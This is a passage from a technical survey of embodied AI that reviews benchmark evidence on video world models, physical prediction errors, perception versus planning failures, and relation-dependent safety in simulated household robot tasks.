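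The newest version, Kairos 3.2, appeared in December 2026 and scored 96.5% on LIBERO-Plus, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Kairos 3.2* (2026), a machine-written summary of the research paper. After training on 200,000 hours of first-person video and seeing a few demonstrations of the task, it succeeded in 75.0% of real-robot trials, compared with 46.4% when it trained on only 50,000 hours.

A smaller study with tighter controls found the same trend. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) compared five amounts of first-person video, from zero to 7,831 hours, while keeping the robot data, the number of training updates and the demonstrations fixed. Success on four real dexterous tasks rose with every increase in video. The video came with records of hand movements, so the gain may come as much from learning how hands move as from learning how objects behave.

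Kairos 3.2 can also use its world model while it works, to compare possible actions and choose one. On RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, this raised the success rate from 90.6% to 91.3%. If a model gains 29 points from training on more video and less than one from using its predictions to choose actions, most of the benefit of prediction may come during training, when it shapes what the model represents. Some designs already rely on prediction during training. According to Le Fil Robotique, InternW0-Δ, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, learns to anticipate changes in the scene during training but doesn't have to generate a full video when it acts.

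### Physical errors in generated video

Developers of video models often argue that a system must learn how the world works to generate realistic video. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 physical events, such as a falling domino chain, and had models continue each video from its opening. Their score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real versions. A score of 100% means that the two versions match as closely as two real recordings of the same event.

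The best model, VideoPoet, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, yet it scored 10.0%. Across the models, realism was not clearly related to physical accuracy. Scores rose quickly after these early systems. By April 2025, MAGI-1, an open model, had scored 56.0% on the same test when given the first seconds of the event, according to its developers. The gap between realism and accuracy is a more lasting result than the scores, because nothing in a video generator's training penalises a wrong but natural-looking outcome more than a slightly blurred correct one.

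Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, using simulated balls and squares whose motion follows exact laws. Their models predicted familiar situations almost perfectly. They failed outside the range of the training data, and larger models failed too. When the training videos contained only slow and fast balls, the models tended to make a medium-speed ball speed up or slow down to match one of those groups. The models behaved as if they were retrieving the nearest training example, matching by colour first, then by size, speed and shape. When a shape appeared in a colour that the training videos had always paired with another shape, a model would keep the colour and change the shape. This may be related to the VLMs' association of blue with faster motion, though the two kinds of model differ greatly.

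Prediction error makes it easier to test whether a model has learned object permanence, the fact that things continue to exist when hidden. A researcher shows the model two versions of a clip in which a ball rolls behind a screen. When the screen drops, the ball is still there in one version and gone in the other. A model that has learned permanence should have a larger error for the version where it is gone. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) found that V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, passed such tests 98% of the time on one benchmark, while models that predict pixels were near chance. They took this as evidence that predicting features teaches intuitive physics. But on *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), which uses more complex and realistic scenes, most models scored about 50%, the score for guessing, while people were almost perfect.

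For a robot, the worst failure would be a prediction that doesn't depend on the action. Suppose the gripper closes 3 cm to the left of the mug's handle. A model trained only on successful attempts may still generate a video of the mug rising, because the mug always rose in its training data. *OpenWAM* (2026) notes that LIBERO's demonstrations contain essentially one successful continuation from each state, which is enough for imitation but teaches a model little about what other movements would do. It therefore returned the simulator to states from ten long tasks and executed altered movements, turning 500 demonstrations into 32,000 alternative sequences.

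GWM measured the same problem. When it generated the future as video with a model called DreamDojo and scored that video against the instruction, the robot completed 17% of the held-out tasks, compared with 87% with predicted features. The video model may have ignored the movement, or it may have produced images that the scoring model interpreted poorly, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. *World-in-World* (2025), which used several video generators to control simulated agents, found that success depended more on how closely the video followed the agent's actions than on how good it looked. Further training on recorded actions and their results also helped more than switching to a better video generator.

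Defenders of video models can reply that planning doesn't require exact physics. A planner comparing three ways of reaching for the mug only needs to rank them correctly, and it can do that even if the model wrongly predicts how the water in the sink will splash. Runway found some support for this when it ran robot policies inside its video model and the results had a correlation of 0.95 with those from real robots. That makes the model useful for comparing policies, but the correlation is weaker evidence that it can predict any single movement, because errors that cancel out over hundreds of trials can still make the robot drop a particular mug.

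## Where grounding errors enter complete tasks

A robot can fail to put the red mug in the dishwasher because the VLM picked the wrong mug, the plan left the door closed, or the gripper slipped. A success rate for the whole task doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### Replacing one component with the correct answer

One way to find the weak link is to replace a single component's output with the correct answer, leave everything else alone and run the task again:

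gain = success with the correct output − success with the component's own output

If the robot succeeds 40% of the time with the VLM's location for the mug and 85% with the true location, wrong locations lower its success rate by 45 percentage points. Some experiments in earlier sections made this kind of comparison. ReKep's success rate rose 24 points when people supplied its constraints, whereas Grounded World Model's rose only six points with a perfect prediction of the future.

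The gains from correcting different components don't simply add up. Suppose the robot locates the mug in half of its attempts and, independently, manages the grasp in half, so it succeeds 25% of the time. Correcting either location or grasping alone would raise this to 50%, but correcting both would raise it to 100%. Correcting one component may also produce no gain because another fails in the same trials. Supplying the correct answer can reveal more than the component was supposed to find, as when naming the part of an object also hinted at the action.

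### How small errors accumulate

If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(task succeeds) = pⁿ

If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For the whole task to succeed 95% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

Retries make the task more likely to succeed. Suppose the robot detects every failed step and tries it once more, with the same 95% chance of success. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time, so the ten-step task succeeds 97.5% of the time. If the robot detects only 80% of its failures, the task succeeds 89% of the time.

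Both figures assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a robot can try again after dropping a sponge, not after breaking a glass. And if the VLM has mistaken a red bowl for the mug, it will probably do so again from the same position. The formula can also underestimate task success when failures occur together. If one kitchen in twenty has lighting that ruins every step, and nothing goes wrong in the others, the average success rate is 95% both for each step and for the whole task.

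### Repeated attempts at easy questions

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how often models get easy questions right every time. The test isn't about robotics, but more than half of its 544 questions include an image. One question, for example, is how many mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers put each one to a model six times. They then estimated the chance that the model would answer all four variants correctly four times each. For a variant with c correct answers out of six, the chance of drawing four correct ones is

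C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. The family's score is the product over its four variants. Suppose a model misses one variant once and makes no other mistakes. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its family score is 5/15, or 33%.

In November 2026, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try but averaged 86% on the stricter measure of consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on consistency.

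The results also suggest that repeating a question corrects few errors. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on a single try, and at least one of four tries was correct for 97.0%. The second figure would have been close to 100% if errors had been independent across tries, so most errors recurred when the question was repeated. Errors were closer to independent across variants of a question. A robot might therefore gain more from moving its camera than from querying the same image twice, although the variants changed details of the question or picture, not the viewpoint.

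Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and most of them were misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A separate AI model classified the errors, and a second model's classification put the share at 72%. These figures are less representative of everyday use than of the test, because the researchers kept only questions that some model had already failed. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its consistency by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but by only 3.1 points on vision tasks.

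### Locating an object before grasping it

Shan, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied the replacement method to grasping in *EPIC-Bench*. In a simulator, a VLM located the object that an instruction referred to, and an existing grasping program used the location to pick it up. They compared three kinds of location: the VLM's bounding box, a more precise mask derived from its answer, and the correct mask. They also replaced simple names, such as "cookie box", with descriptions, such as "the red object pointed to by the scissors", without changing the target objects.

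| Model and instruction | Object located | Grasped, predicted box | Grasped, predicted mask | Grasped, correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, simple | 80.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3, description | 45.5% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, simple | 36.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2, description | 14.0% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 90.0% |

With the correct mask, the grasping program failed only 10% of the time. For Gemini 3, replacing the predicted mask with the correct one raised the success rate by 15 points on simple instructions and 46 points on descriptions. The harder wording did not affect the grasp itself, so the extra failures came from identifying the intended object.

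Precision also mattered: when Gemini 3 had located a simply named object, the robot grasped it 57.5% of the time with a box and 85.0% with a mask, because a box in a cluttered scene also includes parts of other objects. GPT-5.2's grasp rate on descriptions is higher than its location rate because the robot tried to grasp something even when the model had failed to locate the target, and sometimes got the right object. The experiment covered only ten tasks per condition, with ten trials each, but gains of 46 to 64 points are too large for the small sample to matter much.

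The benchmark has 6,661 hand-checked examples in 23 tasks, including finding objects, walkable floor, and places to touch or put things. Most of the score depends on how closely the model's region overlaps the correct mask. Of 82 model variants, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest at 54.8, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 54.7. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 43.2. Models built for robotics had no clear advantage, and the best of them, RoboBrain2-32B, scored 39.3.

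Models scored lowest on affordance regions, the part of an object to use for a given task. Gemini 3 Pro scored 30.4, GPT-5.5 scored 24.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.8. In the examples Shan and colleagues show, models tended to mark the whole object instead of the part. Models counted targets nearly as well as people when there was exactly one, but did much worse when there were several or none.

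Two features of the scoring make the models look worse than they are. Most of the models can only draw boxes, and a box can't match the outline of a handle. Using SAM 3 to turn boxes into masks raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.9 to 63.3. Annotators also marked where a person would most likely touch an object. For picking up a cup, they usually marked the handle or the body, so a model that chose the rim lost points even if a gripper could have held the cup there.

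### Planning errors without any images

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Embodied Agent Interface*, removed perception from the problem. They gave 18 language models a correct written description of a simulated home, so no model could misread an image. They tested four jobs separately, supplying correct data for the rest:

- turning an instruction into a formal goal
- dividing the goal into subgoals
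- choosing a sequence of actions
- writing the preconditions and effects of each action

The models still made many errors. The researchers put the rate of plans that couldn't run at 45.2%, with missing steps at 19.5% and unnecessary steps at 14.2%. A missing step usually meant an overlooked precondition, such as taking something out of a closed box without opening it. These are results for action sequences in BEHAVIOR, a simulator whose tasks took 14.6 steps on average:

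| Model | Reached the goal | Missing step | Wrong order | Action the object doesn't allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 36% | 9% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| o1-preview | 81% | 6% | 0% | 2% |

The models seldom chose an action that an object didn't allow. Their main problem was leaving out an action that had to come first. But o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, made a sixth as many of these errors as GPT-4o. The models all date from 2024, so the table is better evidence that such errors can occur without vision than of how common they are now.

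Some errors came from the way people talk. For the task "serve a meal", every model set the goal of putting the chicken on the table, when the correct goal was to put it on a plate. People commonly say they put the chicken on the table without mentioning the plate, but a robot that follows those words literally will place the food directly on the tabletop.

### Whether the task needs vision

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *EmbodiedBench*, tested 19 VLMs on 1,128 simulated tasks in four environments. In two of them, the model chose from named skills such as "find an apple". In the others, it had to give small movements, either to steer a robot through a home or to position an arm. The researchers also ran GPT-4o without images:

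| Environment | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Household skills, EB-ALFRED | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Household skills, EB-Habitat | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Navigation | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| Arm movements | 28.9% | 16.2% |

Images made little difference when the model worked with named skills, because the skill list and the simulator's written feedback provided much of what it needed. An error analysis covered 110 of GPT-4o's failures. In EB-ALFRED, 55% of the errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and 4% in perception. Missing steps made up 23%, and in 13% the model stopped because it wrongly judged the task complete. The low share of perception errors doesn't show that GPT-4o saw well, because it did just as well on these tasks without images.

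For arm movements, perception accounted for 33% of the errors and planning for 44%. The true share for perception may be higher, because the planning category included inaccurate gripper positions, which can result from misjudging where an object is. Software also helped the model by marking the objects with boxes and estimating their positions. Without the boxes, GPT-4o's success on the basic arm tasks fell from 39.6% to 27.1%.

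### The newest scores

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best original score on EB-ALFRED, 64.0%. *RoboAgent* (2026) lists the slightly newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 67.7%. In May 2026, *EmbodiSkill* reported 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 70.9% for GPT-5.2 on ALFWorld, a related household test.

Robot control tasks remain much harder. In *EmbodiedLab* (October 2026), models observed a workbench through three cameras and operated a robot in 35 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41.4%, GPT-6 Astra in 35.7% and GPT-6.1 Sol in 25.7%. The top two differed by the equivalent of two tasks, and their scores for partial progress were nearly the same, at 64.4 and 62.5 out of 100.

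In November, *Embodied First Exam* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 solved 26% of its tests when it ran in the agent program Codex and 25% in Claude Code, so the surrounding software wasn't what limited this model. The study also found that losing hold of an object made up a larger share of GPT-6 Astra's failures than of any other agent's. GPT-6 Astra also reached more of the stages where it had to hold something, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that it is worse at holding objects. As agents improve at the early steps of a task, more of their remaining failures will occur in the later steps.

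### When a relation makes an ordinary action unsafe

A robot can also complete a task and still do harm on the way. Suppose someone asks it to move a tray with a glass on it. Moving a tray is normally safe, but here the robot has to take the glass off first. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRelBench*, built 248 simulated household tasks around such relations, along with 259 control tasks whose risks didn't depend on a relation. Each risky action aₖ has a safety condition g, and the rule is

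if the robot performs aₖ, then g must be true in the state just before it

For the tray, g is the condition that nothing stands on it. Checking only the final state could miss a violation, because the glass might not break.

The benchmark covers objects that support, contain or stand close to one another. These are the results for GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score on the relation tasks:

| Relation | Completed | Completed safely | Control: completed | Control: completed safely |
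|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 79% | 49% | 94% | 93% |
| Containment | 87% | 34% | 86% | 3% |
| Proximity | 53% | 37% | 99% | 99% |
| Average | 73% | 40% | 93% | 65% |

Across all seven models, average completion on the relation tasks ranged from 52% to 73%, and safe completion from 16% to 40%. The support tasks give the clearest evidence that relations are the problem. GPT-5.4's completion rate was 15 points lower on these tasks than on the controls, but its safe completion rate was 44 points lower. The containment comparison shows no such effect, since the controls had difficult hazards of their own, which GPT-5.4 handled even worse. GPT-5.4 also failed to finish nearly half of the proximity tasks, so a large part of the drop in safe completion there isn't specific to safety.

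The prompt named the relevant objects, listed what they could do and stated the goal formally, but the model had to get their arrangement from the image. A failure could mean that the model didn't detect the glass on the tray, or that it detected the glass and moved the tray anyway. The researchers also tried adding safety tips for the scene to the support tasks. The tips made some models safer, but not consistently, so ignorance of the hazard can't be the whole explanation. Some models also completed fewer tasks when given the tips.

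### Weak perception or weak use of what is perceived

Perception better explains failures when success depends on an exact location. In EPIC-Bench, supplying the correct mask alone raised grasping success to 90%. In EmbodiedBench, removing the detection boxes reduced GPT-4o's successes on basic arm tasks by almost a third. Humanity's First Exam and *HumanSightBench* (2026) also point to perception. *HumanSightBench* found consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy.

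Weak use better explains the errors in *Embodied Agent Interface*, because those models had a correct description of the scene and still left out the step of opening the box. It also fits robot policies that reach for the usual bottle regardless of the instruction. *SafeRelBench* fits either explanation.

Perception has probably accounted for a growing share of errors, relative to planning, since 2024. Reasoning models make fewer planning errors when they have the facts in writing, but extra reasoning has improved vision much less. However, this comparison is based on different tests and models. A direct test would give a current model the same tasks twice, once with images and once with a correct written description of the scene.

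A VLM can make what looks like a perception error, such as miscounting mugs, either because its image tokens lack the necessary detail or because the language model fails to retrieve it. The attribute-binding experiments mostly pointed to the language model, since the image tokens already held nearly all the information needed. A sharper camera or a better encoder would do little to fix retrieval errors. Training the model to point to each object before answering might help more, as it did for counting in simple scenes.
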